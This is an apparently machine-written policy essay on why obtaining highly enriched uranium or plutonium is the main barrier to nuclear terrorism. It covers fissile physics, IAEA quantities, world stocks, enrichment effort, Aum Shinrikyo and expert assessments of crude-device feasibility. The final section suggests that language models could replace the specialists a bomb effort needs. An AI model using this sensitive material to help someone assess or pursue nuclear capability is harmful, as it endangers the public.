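# Fissile material as the main physical barrier to nuclear terrorism

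## What fissile material is, how much a bomb takes and who holds it

Nuclear terrorism, in the narrow sense, means the use of a nuclear explosive by a group that is not a state. Such a group might try to steal a finished weapon or make a crude one, which specialists call an improvised nuclear device. Making one takes highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in useful amounts. The US National Academies report *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that getting enough HEU is the hardest step in making an improvised device, and that a determined group may be able to acquire the expertise to make a crude one. Many scholars agree, and governments have based much of their policy on that judgement. Sceptics think it underestimates the work that remains once a group has the material.

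### The chain reaction

A nuclear explosion gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, the nucleus can split and release energy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that the split also releases one or more neutrons. If, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station. If more than one does, the number of fissions multiplies with every generation. In a bomb, this must happen over many generations in a tiny fraction of a second, before the material blows apart and the reaction stops.

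Because there is so little time, very few materials can be used in a bomb. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed. Most reactors slow them down, usually with water, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. This allows a reactor to run on fuel that is mostly something else. A bomb has no time for this, so it needs a material in which fast neutrons alone can keep the reaction growing. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) makes this the defining test, given the right quantity, purity and geometry. Uranium-238, the common form of uranium, cannot support such a reaction because it absorbs or slows too many neutrons and releases too few. The higher its share in a lump of uranium, the larger the lump must be, and above a certain share no size is enough.

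Physicists call a nucleus "fissile" if slow neutrons can split it, so even ordinary reactor fuel contains fissile atoms. In security policy, "fissile material" means only material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice is highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium.

### The materials

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment, an industrial process that usually relies on gas centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the standard bands. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is low-enriched, and uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched (HEU). Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than 5%, while weapons programmes usually go above 90% to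 reduce the mass of uranium a bomb needs.

The 20% line is partly a convention. Some small reactor designs would use uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, called HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium). The same appendix cites studies showing that uranium enriched above 10% could be used in a practical weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, still treats uranium as directly usable in a bomb from 20%, and most national rules follow it. For now, the debate over HALEU is mainly about how tightly to guard a future fuel.

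Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90% plutonium-239. The plutonium in spent fuel from power stations is typically only 50–60% plutonium-239, but the appendix to Kristensen and Korda describes this reactor-grade material as usable even in a first-generation weapon design. Separated plutonium in civil stores should therefore be counted together with military plutonium, and the term "weapons-usable material" covers both, as well as HEU.

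Hospitals use small sealed sources of other radioactive isotopes, such as cobalt-60 or caesium-137, to kill tumours or sterilise blood. No quantity of these will sustain a chain reaction, but they could be used in a "dirty bomb", in which ordinary explosive scatters radioactive material. The blast is no bigger than the explosive alone would produce, and the further harm comes from contamination, the cost of the clean-up and fear. A nuclear explosive, by contrast, releases the energy of fission and can destroy the centre of a city. US security rules for radioactive sources, which FindLaw reproduces, set a separate radioactivity threshold for each isotope. The thresholds for HEU and plutonium are weights, because the amount of material determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Radioactive sources are far more widespread than weapons-usable material, and the difficulty of obtaining that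 material is no guide to how hard it would be to make a dirty bomb.

### Why power-reactor fuel is a poor target

Fuel for ordinary power stations is by far the most common form of processed nuclear material, but it would be of little use to a bomb maker. Fresh fuel, at 5% uranium-235 or less, cannot explode in any quantity. A thief would need an enrichment plant to enrich it further. The international rules on physical protection put such fuel in the lowest of three categories regardless of quantity, as the table in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110* shows.

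Spent fuel from the most common type of reactor is only about 1% plutonium by weight. Eight kilograms of plutonium, the planning figure for one bomb, would be spread through some 800 kg of spent fuel, mixed with fission products that give off intense radiation. The protection rules let states guard irradiated HEU or plutonium fuel one category less strictly while its dose rate exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre. Several hours at that rate would probably kill a person, and recently discharged fuel emits far more radiation. Anyone who stole the fuel would still need a reprocessing plant, with remote handling, to extract the plutonium. The radiation weakens as the fission products decay, and once the dose rate falls to the threshold, the rules treat the material as unirradiated.

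The IAEA estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into finished metal components. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume a well-prepared state that has already built every plant, tested the processes and readied the rest of the device. For a group that has done none of this, only the ranking is informative, and power-reactor fuel ranks as the slowest to convert.

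Reactor fuel is a poor target for theft when it is low-enriched or highly radioactive, but some fuel is neither. Some research reactors run on HEU, and some power reactors use mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium that is not strongly radioactive until it has been in a reactor. Matthew Bunn of Harvard's Belfer Center has argued that security for these fuels should not be relaxed just because their plutonium or HEU is diluted. He thinks a group able to build a bomb from the pure material would have a good chance of recovering that material from fresh fuel, which is the easier task. US regulators reached the same conclusion about MOX in the 1970s.

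### How much a bomb takes

The usual measure is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU. These figures allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with a critical mass, the amount that will just sustain a chain reaction. Because the 25 kg counts only the uranium-235, a significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or about 42 kg enriched to 60%.

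The significant quantity is best read as a rough planning unit for one bomb's worth of material, and if anything a generous one. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it is a mistake to describe it as the minimum for a bomb, as people often do. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. The quantity also determines how often inspectors must visit. Moore estimates that a cut from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat any revision as a political matter.

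The rules for guarding fissile material use lower thresholds. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sorts material into three categories. Category I, the strictest, begins at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in unirradiated HEU. Anyone storing a Category I amount during an international shipment must keep it in a protected area, admit only people whose trustworthiness has been checked, and post guards in close contact with a response force. Here too, only the uranium-235 counts. IAEA's *Guidance and considerations for implementation of INFCIRC/225/Rev.3* (1997) gives the example of 10 kg of uranium at 90%, which contains 9 kg of uranium-235 and so falls in Category I. Fifteen kilograms at 20% contains only 3 kg and falls in Category II.

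The Category I thresholds are a quarter of the significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for HEU. The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections that should reveal whether a state has diverted a bomb's worth of material from its civil programme. The categories, as the IAEA guidance explains, concern theft. A thief might steal from several places or return to the same one, and four thefts of 2 kg make up a significant quantity of plutonium, so strict protection has to start well below the amount needed for a whole bomb.

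HALEU never reaches Category I under this scheme, whatever the quantity, because it is enriched to less than 20%. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* proposes protection similar to Category I for amounts containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235. If reactors that burn HALEU become common, the present categories will understate how much sensitive material needs guarding.

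### Who holds it

The most careful public estimates come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control specialists. In *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), IPFM estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. The SIPRI yearbook, drawing on the same researchers, gives 565 tonnes of plutonium because it accounts differently for some civil stocks. The country figures below come from the yearbook.

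| Holder | HEU, tonnes | of which in or available for weapons | Separated plutonium, tonnes | of which in or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| Japan | counted under "all others" | none | 44.4 | none |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 |
| India | 6 | none | 12 | 0.7 |
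| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All others | about 5 | 0.3 | about 1 | about 1 |

HEU is overwhelmingly military. About 1,100 tonnes, nearly nine-tenths of the total, is in weapons or available for them, and much of the rest is a US reserve for naval reactors. Strictly civil HEU amounts to a few tens of tonnes. By contrast, only about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, a quarter of the total, is in weapons or available for them. The other 430 tonnes includes plutonium that the American and Russian governments at some point declared surplus to their weapons programmes, and most of the American part is still in the form of weapon components. The civil stocks that IPFM lists add up to roughly 340 tonnes, or 60% of all separated plutonium. Britain, France, Russia and Japan own nearly all of this civil plutonium.

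The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that scores countries on nuclear security in its NTI Index, reported in September 2026 that Russia and the United States together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. The table is consistent with NTI (2026). The two countries hold about 93% of the HEU but only about half of the plutonium. NTI also found that the HEU total is slowly shrinking while reprocessing countries accumulate plutonium. France's own plutonium holding rose by 3 tonnes in one year, to 99.25 tonnes, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

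Many of these totals are outsiders' estimates with large uncertainties, as IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* acknowledges, although official figures exist for American and British weapons material and for most civil plutonium. The estimate for Russia's military HEU has an uncertainty of plus or minus 120 tonnes.

Dividing the stocks by the significant quantities gives a rough number of bombs they could supply. At 8 kg per bomb, 570,000 kg of plutonium is enough for about 71,000. The significant quantity for HEU is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. Most of the HEU stock is enriched to between 90% and 93%. If all 1,240 tonnes were enriched to 90%, they would contain about 1,116 tonnes of uranium-235, enough for about 44,600 bombs. The combined total is about 116,000. The 90% assumption is a little high, because India's naval HEU and parts of other stocks are well below it, but even an average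 of 70% would leave the total above 100,000. The margin of error on Russia's military HEU alone is equivalent to more than 4,000 bombs.

Much of this material is inside finished warheads, and the significant quantity is a planning figure, so the total is not a count of bombs that terrorists could build. Still, weapons-usable material is not scarce in the way a rare mineral is. One significant quantity of plutonium is about fourteen millionths of the world's separated stock. If every government halved its holdings, more than 50,000 bombs' worth would remain.

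Few people have access to fissile material. Only 22 countries have at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, according to the National Academies and NTI. Within those countries the material belongs to governments or their licensed operators, who keep it under guard at a limited number of sites, and there is no lawful market where a private buyer could get it. States without nuclear weapons hold only a little over 4 tonnes of HEU, which the IAEA counts as 158 significant quantities, but even that is far more than a group would need for one bomb. The strength of the barrier therefore depends much less on how many tonnes exist than on how well each holder controls its material and whether anyone without a state's backing could make their own.

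## Why a group without a state cannot make its own material

William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, writes that fissile material can be made, stolen or bought. Most writers on nuclear terrorism dismiss the first option in a sentence. Matthew Bunn, in *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* in Issues in Science and Technology, calls HEU and separated plutonium too difficult for terrorist groups to produce. In the Belfer Center's *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected*, he and Evgeniy Maslin write, slightly more cautiously, that production is "almost certainly beyond" terrorists. They conclude that securing states' stocks would prevent nuclear terrorism. That conclusion depends on terrorists being unable to make their own material, because guarding stocks would not stop a group that could.

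To support the claim that a group without a state cannot make its own fissile material, Bunn and Maslin point out that producing the material took more than 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Enrichment has become far cheaper since then, so the claim needs better support than the experience of the 1940s.

### Why isotopes are hard to separate

Chemical processing is no help in separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), explains that the two isotopes have the same number of protons and electrons, so their chemical behaviour is essentially identical. A uranium-238 nucleus has three more neutrons, a mass difference of 1.27% according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and every enrichment process so far has relied on this difference directly or indirectly.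 Because the difference is so small, one machine shifts the proportions only slightly, and a plant has to repeat the step many times. A separate chemical plant must also convert the uranium to a gas beforehand.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). The unit accounts for how much uranium the plant processes, how rich the product is in uranium-235 and how much uranium-235 remains in the waste. It does not depend on the technology, so engineers can use it to compare a wartime factory fairly with a modern one.

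Holdren's example starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. Producing a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5% takes 7.3 separative work units (SWU), while a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at 93% takes 202. Twenty-five kilograms of the weapons-grade uranium therefore take about 5,000 SWU, the usual rule of thumb for one bomb.

In the same example, the plant needs 232 kg of natural uranium for every kilogram of product, or 5.8 tonnes for the full 25 kg. It needs this much because a kilogram of natural uranium contains only about 7 grams of uranium-235, and 3 of those end up in the waste.

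Holdren calculates that 71% of the work of enriching uranium to 93% uranium-235 is done by the time it reaches 5%. This is why international inspectors watch even plants that make only reactor fuel. Stolen reactor fuel would save much of the enrichment work for anyone who had an enrichment plant.

Five thousand SWU is tiny by industry standards. The table compares it with figures from Holdren, the World Nuclear Association and Zhang's *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (2026).

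| | SWU a year | Equivalent in lots of 5,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|
| World commercial capacity, 2025 | 62.9 million | about 12,600 |
| Georges Besse II plant, France | 7.5 million | 1,500 |
| One new Chinese plant, at Lanzhou | 1.5–2 million | 300–400 |
| Fuel for one large power reactor | 146,000 | 29 |
| Iran's estimated capacity before the strikes of June 2025 | 60,000–100,000 | 12–20 |

Iran's enrichment plants could not have fuelled its one power reactor, but in theory they had enough capacity for a dozen or more bombs a year. At the March 2022 spot price of $92 per SWU, a utility would have paid about $460,000 for the enrichment work needed for one bomb. But commercial operators sell low-enriched fuel to licensed customers. A group could not order weapons-grade uranium from them, so it would need its own plant.

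Commercial enrichment plants cost billions of dollars, but they are hundreds of times larger than a bomb maker would need, so their price is a poor guide to the cost of a small plant. The French company Areva once planned an American plant of 3.3 million SWU a year for $2 billion, and Power Magazine's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* describes another multibillion-dollar investment, for 2.1 million SWU.

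### Why plutonium is no easier

Obtaining plutonium doesn't require separating isotopes, because plutonium is a different element from uranium and the two can be separated chemically. But making it requires a reactor, and extracting it requires a heavily shielded reprocessing plant because spent fuel is so radioactive.

Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal and protect. Iran has a large power reactor and a few research reactors but no reprocessing plant, and he thinks uranium is currently its only route to making its own fissile material. A group with neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant would be much further from making plutonium than Iran is.

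### What production has cost states

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at about $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, $390 million for Hanford, which made plutonium, and $74 million for Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. In 1996 dollars, Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost about $18 billion. On his blog Restricted Data (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand staff at most, while a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 at its wartime peak. He also calculates that some 80% of the project's money went on plants for fissile material, which is lower than Bunn and Maslin's figure for "effort" but still most of the total.

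Those sums reflect the circumstances of the war. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* notes that Oak Ridge pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel. Nobody yet knew which would work best, and the army was in a hurry. A later programme could use just one proven method.

Iraq tried to make its own fissile material in secret. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) describes what UN inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. Over ten years, Iraq had committed equipment and people worth perhaps $5–10 billion, including an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. It relied mainly on a version of the electromagnetic process that Oak Ridge had used in the 1940s. Its factory was still 18 to 30 months from producing enough material for one bomb.

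Other estimates differ on the details. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* counts about 7,000 people in the two main nuclear organisations and attributes the $5–10 billion to enrichment alone. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts spending on the electromagnetic route at up to $8 billion. It casts more doubt on the timetable, finding no sign that Iraq would have avoided serious trouble in moving from a pilot plant to full production. Iraq also had a small centrifuge programme, but lacked the hands-on experience to take it beyond the laboratory.

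Libya tried to buy the ability to enrich uranium, which Iraq had tried to develop itself, from A. Q. Khan. Khan had stolen centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and used them for Pakistan's programme. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya had oil money and a supplier who had already built a working enrichment programme, but it still failed, which suggests that the ability to enrich uranium cannot simply be bought.

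Libya bought plans and parts from A. Q. Khan's network but never produced a working programme. Montgomery explains why in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. The original plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they omitted the designers' tacit knowledge, such as why they had chosen one material or tolerance over another. Some of the parts were used or broken. Libya had neither the industry to make replacements nor enough trained people to find out what was wrong, as Khan later remarked.

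American and British intelligence also detected the purchases. They knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, and had it intercepted. Libya then gave up the programme, and its centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge.

Libya's failure may not have been due to technical difficulty alone. Montgomery notes that its government may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, in which case it had less reason to persevere. North Korea got a better design from the same network and had probably learned to make the parts itself by 2009. Equipment from abroad was nearly useless to a state unless it already had engineers and factories.

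### Aum Shinrikyo's uranium venture

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed commuters on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995, is the one well-documented case of a group without a state trying to make its own fissile material. It was unusually well equipped. CIFS Australia puts its assets at more than $1 billion, and RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) counts more than 300 scientists among its recruits, though none was clearly a nuclear physicist. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a nuclear Armageddon. The cult first hoped to buy a warhead in Russia, and when that failed it looked for uranium.

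Naruhito Noda, a former member of the cult, said in VICE's *A Doomsday Cult Bought This Farm to Build Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the group looked to Australia because it had much more uranium than Japan, which had hardly any. In April 1993 three members flew to Perth and toured remote farms. They chose Banjawarn, a sheep station of about 500,000 acres in an area with a known uranium deposit.

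The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gives the costs. The cult paid about $400,000 for the station through a front company and about $4,700 for each of eight mining leases. When Asahara arrived in September with 24 followers, the party paid over $20,000 in excess baggage fees and over $15,000 in customs duty on its chemicals and mining equipment. Including two small fines, the recorded spending comes to about $475,000, not counting wages, flights and laboratory equipment.

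The cult did very little mining. It brought a mechanical ditch digger and picks, hired a backhoe for three days and set up a laboratory with a small rock crusher. Its members asked a geologist about shipping ore to Japan in drums. They apparently hoped to enrich it there with lasers, a method no commercial plant uses even now. RAND concludes that they found little uranium.

Even if the ore had contained 0.1% uranium, a common grade, the group would have had to mine nearly 6,000 tonnes of rock to get the 5.8 tonnes of uranium in Holdren's example. The result would still have been natural uranium.

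Customs officers searched the whole Aum party on arrival and seized its chemicals. In October the immigration department, acting on police information, refused new visas to Asahara and more than a dozen followers. Two other members stayed at the station until the following April, and the manager they hired saw no mineral exploration. Aum also tested sarin on sheep there, then sold the property in July 1994 for $237,000.

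According to RAND, Aum abandoned its nuclear effort because chemical weapons were easier, its sarin work was much further along, and Asahara had prophesied Armageddon for 1995, which gave him a deadline. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) put more weight on the cult's fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership, which hampered both its nuclear and its chemical projects. If they are right, a more disciplined group might have gone further. Aum gave up at the mining stage, so its failure is poor evidence of how such a group would have fared with conversion or enrichment. It does show that hundreds of scientists and a great deal of money were not enough to get the work started.

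### Cheap centrifuges and hidden groups

The most serious challenge to the premise comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build basic gas centrifuges, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He adds that a secret centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect.

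The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp as writing that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million, which is far less than the wartime bill and about 2% of what Aum reportedly owned.

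If Kemp is right, the billions that America and Iraq spent do not show that a group without a state could not afford enrichment. But the 21 centrifuge programmes he studied were all national, and he told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a country still faces the difficulty of knowing how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as places where political and bureaucratic failings got in the way.

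The $20 million is the price of a plant for an organisation that can do the development work. Kemp, whom Montgomery cites, estimates that countries designing simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average, while Pakistan, working from Khan's stolen plans, took six. National laboratories did this work with stable staff and the freedom to fail and try again. A clandestine group would have to keep several dozen specialists together for years without any of them talking, and a mistake that would only delay a state could expose the whole project.

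Kemp's point about detection also applies less well to a group. A state hiding a centrifuge plant from foreigners will have the help of its own police, customs service and tax office, but a group has to hide from them as well. Suppliers can also alert the authorities. In 1993 an American company became suspicious of Aum's order for a laser measuring system with possible nuclear uses and contacted the export authorities, and the sale fell through.

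Aum, however, built sarin production facilities in Japan, where strong legal protection for religious organisations let it operate with little interference. A group can evidently hide industrial work for a time, even in a well-policed country.

Enrichment requires more than a single hidden workshop, though. The group would need tonnes of uranium, a chemical plant to turn it into gas, machines that ran reliably for months, and another process to turn the product into metal. These require different skills, and failure in any one of them would leave the group with nothing usable. An organisation capable of all this would also have quicker ways to do harm, as Aum found with sarin.

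The argument that a group cannot make its own material is therefore strong for a group living under someone else's government. It is weaker for one that controls territory or has a friendly host, because such a group can build openly and more closely resembles Kemp's small, poor state. Al-Qaeda had the Taliban's protection in Afghanistan and consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists there. RAND found that it made little progress towards a weapon, and counts it with Aum as evidence that neither money nor a sanctuary guarantees success. But Afghanistan had very little industry, so al-Qaeda's failure there is weak evidence of what a group with engineers, factories and a government's protection could do.

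## How much of a barrier is knowing how to build a bomb

A group that obtained HEU or separated plutonium would still have to build a working device. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, argue that people who play down nuclear terrorism often overlook that getting the material is the hardest part of making a bomb. This does not establish how hard the remaining steps are, and Bunn and Wier rank a nuclear attack among the most difficult operations a terrorist group could attempt.

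As far as the public record shows, no terrorist group has ever had enough fissile material for a bomb, so the evidence about whether one would know how to build it is indirect. Some comes from an American experiment in the 1960s, and most of the rest is the judgement of people who had worked on real nuclear weapons.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the spring of 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth country", could design one without help. It gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. One dropped out and the laboratory replaced him.

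The physicists could use only unclassified publications, with basic computing and technical support from the laboratory. They were told to design an explosive with a militarily significant yield, meaning that building a few would affect a small nation's foreign relations. Of the two basic types of fission bomb, one is much simpler. According to Bunn and Wier, the physicists chose the harder type because they thought the simpler one would be too easy to impress future employers.

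The physicists finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, and Livermore's weapon experts apparently judged the design credible. One participant called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project", according to the National Security Archive, a group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. The Archive wrote in a 2003 note that the participants learned their device would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Outsiders cannot check the design's credibility or its estimated power, because the Energy Department released the official summary with large parts removed, including the list of publications the physicists had used.

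The experiment is good evidence that capable newcomers could already work out the physics of a bomb in the 1960s. But its conclusion was about a government with limited resources. The physicists had salaries, a well-equipped employer and no police looking for them. They only had to produce a design on paper, and never had to make a component, handle plutonium or find out whether the device would work.

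### What later assessments concluded

In 1977, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, examined whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb. Drawing on classified information, it found that a small group with no access to secret literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device". OTA thought the equipment could cost as little as a fraction of a million dollars. The group would need at least one person who could research and understand the literature in several fields, and one versatile technician.

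Ten years later, five former Los Alamos weapon specialists gave a more guarded answer in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987). Their lead author, J. Carson Mark, had headed the laboratory's theoretical division. They agreed that people with no weapons experience could build a crude device, but thought the group would need careful preparation and at least three or four specialists, quite possibly more. Bunn and Wier consider this perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment of the subject, partly because the five disagreed among themselves and had to negotiate what they could jointly say.

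In 1998 the US Defense Department wrote that terrorists who had the material could "likely" produce a device with a significant nuclear yield, a firmer judgement than OTA's "possibly". In November 2001 the CIA judged that there was a real possibility that al-Qaeda could develop a crude device.

Bunn and Wier also cite a demonstration Joe Biden arranged as chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He asked the three American weapons laboratories whether terrorists with the nuclear material could make a crude bomb, and they said yes. By his account, a few months later they brought such a device to a secure Senate hearing room, having built everything except the nuclear material from parts that anyone could legally buy. This shows that the need for specialised parts is not much of an obstacle. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the builders worked for the most experienced weapons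 laboratories in the world.

In 2024, the National Academies committee judged that a determined group might acquire the expertise to build a bomb. It cited Bunn and Wier's article, which relies on the assessments of 1977, 1987 and 1998. The committee's endorsement carries weight, but it should not count as a new technical finding. The case depends mainly on a few studies, whose detailed reasoning is partly secret, and on repeated agreement among people with access to the secrets.

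The Defense Department has estimated that producing the material accounts for 90% of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. A group that steals the material skips production, so the estimate doesn't establish that stealing enough for a bomb is harder than building the bomb. The difficulty of theft depends on how well the owners guard the material.

### The case for know-how as a serious barrier

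The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi set out the best-known objection in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that much of a weapon designer's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Designers from the American laboratories told them they had worked alongside experienced colleagues for years before they could judge, for example, how far to trust a computer model of an explosion. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, the documents would survive but part of the ability would be lost. The bomb would then be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted to build one would have to reinvent some of what was lost.

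Another argument that written information is not enough to build a bomb comes from the history of the nuclear states. If it were enough, each new programme should have been quicker than the last, because its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and often knew a good deal about how others had made one. But most later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project.

This history is hard to interpret because most of those states had to produce their own material, which could account for much of the delay even if designing the bomb had been easy. The interviews are better evidence of tacit knowledge, but the people interviewed had spent their careers on compact, efficient and highly reliable weapons. Their skills may matter much less to someone who needs none of those qualities.

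A further objection is that a group with a design still has to turn it into a working device. It has to make parts that match the drawings, work out what is wrong with its first attempts, and decide, probably without a test, whether the finished device can be trusted. Libya's centrifuge programme had plans and components but still could not get a plant running. The comparison is imperfect because centrifuges have to spin reliably for months, while a terrorist bomb has to work only once.

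The harder fissile material is to get, the fewer chances a group has to learn how to use it. People acquire tacit knowledge by repetition, and a group with only enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb could not spoil much of it and still build the bomb. A state that produces its own material can make mistakes and try again.

A group might also obtain material in the form of research-reactor fuel or oxide powder rather than the pure metal that bomb makers prefer. Bunn and Wier accept that converting it would take further expertise and equipment, but doubt that this would stop a capable group. They suggest that recovering uranium from research-reactor fuel is about as complex as refining heroin from opium. That may be true of the chemistry, but heroin refiners have a steady supply of raw material and can start again after ruining a batch, which a group with a single stolen supply might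 not be able to do.

It is also hard to recruit even three or four specialists from different fields in secret, and any of them could become an informer. John Mueller, a political scientist, includes recruiting a skilled team among the many steps that would all have to succeed. Al-Qaeda's record suggests that such people are hard to find. Documents recovered in Afghanistan show that it tried to make nerve gas using its own members' expertise and concluded that this had "resulted in a waste of effort and money". Bunn and Wier themselves found no sign that al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo had assembled the capabilities needed for a nuclear bomb.

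Some sceptics go further. Bunn and Wier quote a Russian nuclear security chief who said it was "absolutely impossible" for terrorists to make a bomb even if they had the material. They also quote the German analyst Karl-Heinz Kamp, who pointed out in 1998 that countries with vast resources, such as Iraq, had failed to build one, and found it hard to imagine a small group doing better.

### Why a crude device asks for less

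Bunn and Wier reply that Kamp has confused producing fissile material with building a bomb from it. Iraq spent its billions trying to produce the material, so its failure is weak evidence about whether people could build a bomb from material that somebody else had made.

They also think critics have the wrong kind of weapon in mind. A military bomb has to be safe to store, work reliably after years in storage, use its material efficiently and fit on a missile or an aircraft. A terrorist group could accept a single device that was heavy, dangerous to its makers and quite likely to perform poorly, and could move it by truck or boat. Most of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is about building military weapons.

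Bunn and Wier think a group without a secure base might be able to use a legitimate business in a developed country as cover. They note that South Africa assembled its nuclear weapons in an ordinary-looking warehouse. They concede that losing its sanctuary in Afghanistan disrupted al-Qaeda's efforts, and that an organisation of small, scattered cells would find a long project harder. But if the technical studies are right about how many people a bomb requires, a single cell would be large enough.

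The reply is persuasive against the claim that terrorists could never build a bomb, but it relies partly on a lower standard of success. The less skill a group has, the greater the chance that its device produces a small explosion or none. A group might reasonably hesitate to risk years of work and its only material on such a device when conventional explosives are easier to get and far more predictable. Lack of know-how can therefore deter a group from attempting a bomb that it could have built.

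An explosion equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT would be a failure by military standards, but it would still be far more powerful than any truck bomb of conventional explosive. Bunn and Wier estimate that its radius of destruction would be roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's.

How much know-how a group needs also depends on the material. HEU can be used in the simpler type of bomb, while plutonium requires the harder type. Bunn and Wier expect that, of the few groups able to get material and build the simpler type, many could also build a crude version of the harder one. This is a judgement, since nobody has observed such a group, and the five Los Alamos specialists' emphasis on a broad team suggests more caution. Civil stores hold far more separated plutonium than HEU, so a thief who stole from them would more probably have to build the harder type.

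On this evidence, a lack of know-how would stop most groups but probably not the most capable ones. Bunn and Wier similarly conclude that there would be little reason to be confident that a sophisticated group with enough material would fail.

### What AI could change

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find, explain and combine technical literature. This is close to the job of the first member of OTA's two-person team, and to much of what the Livermore physicists did for three years. If a model could do the same work in weeks, a group would need fewer specialists and less time.

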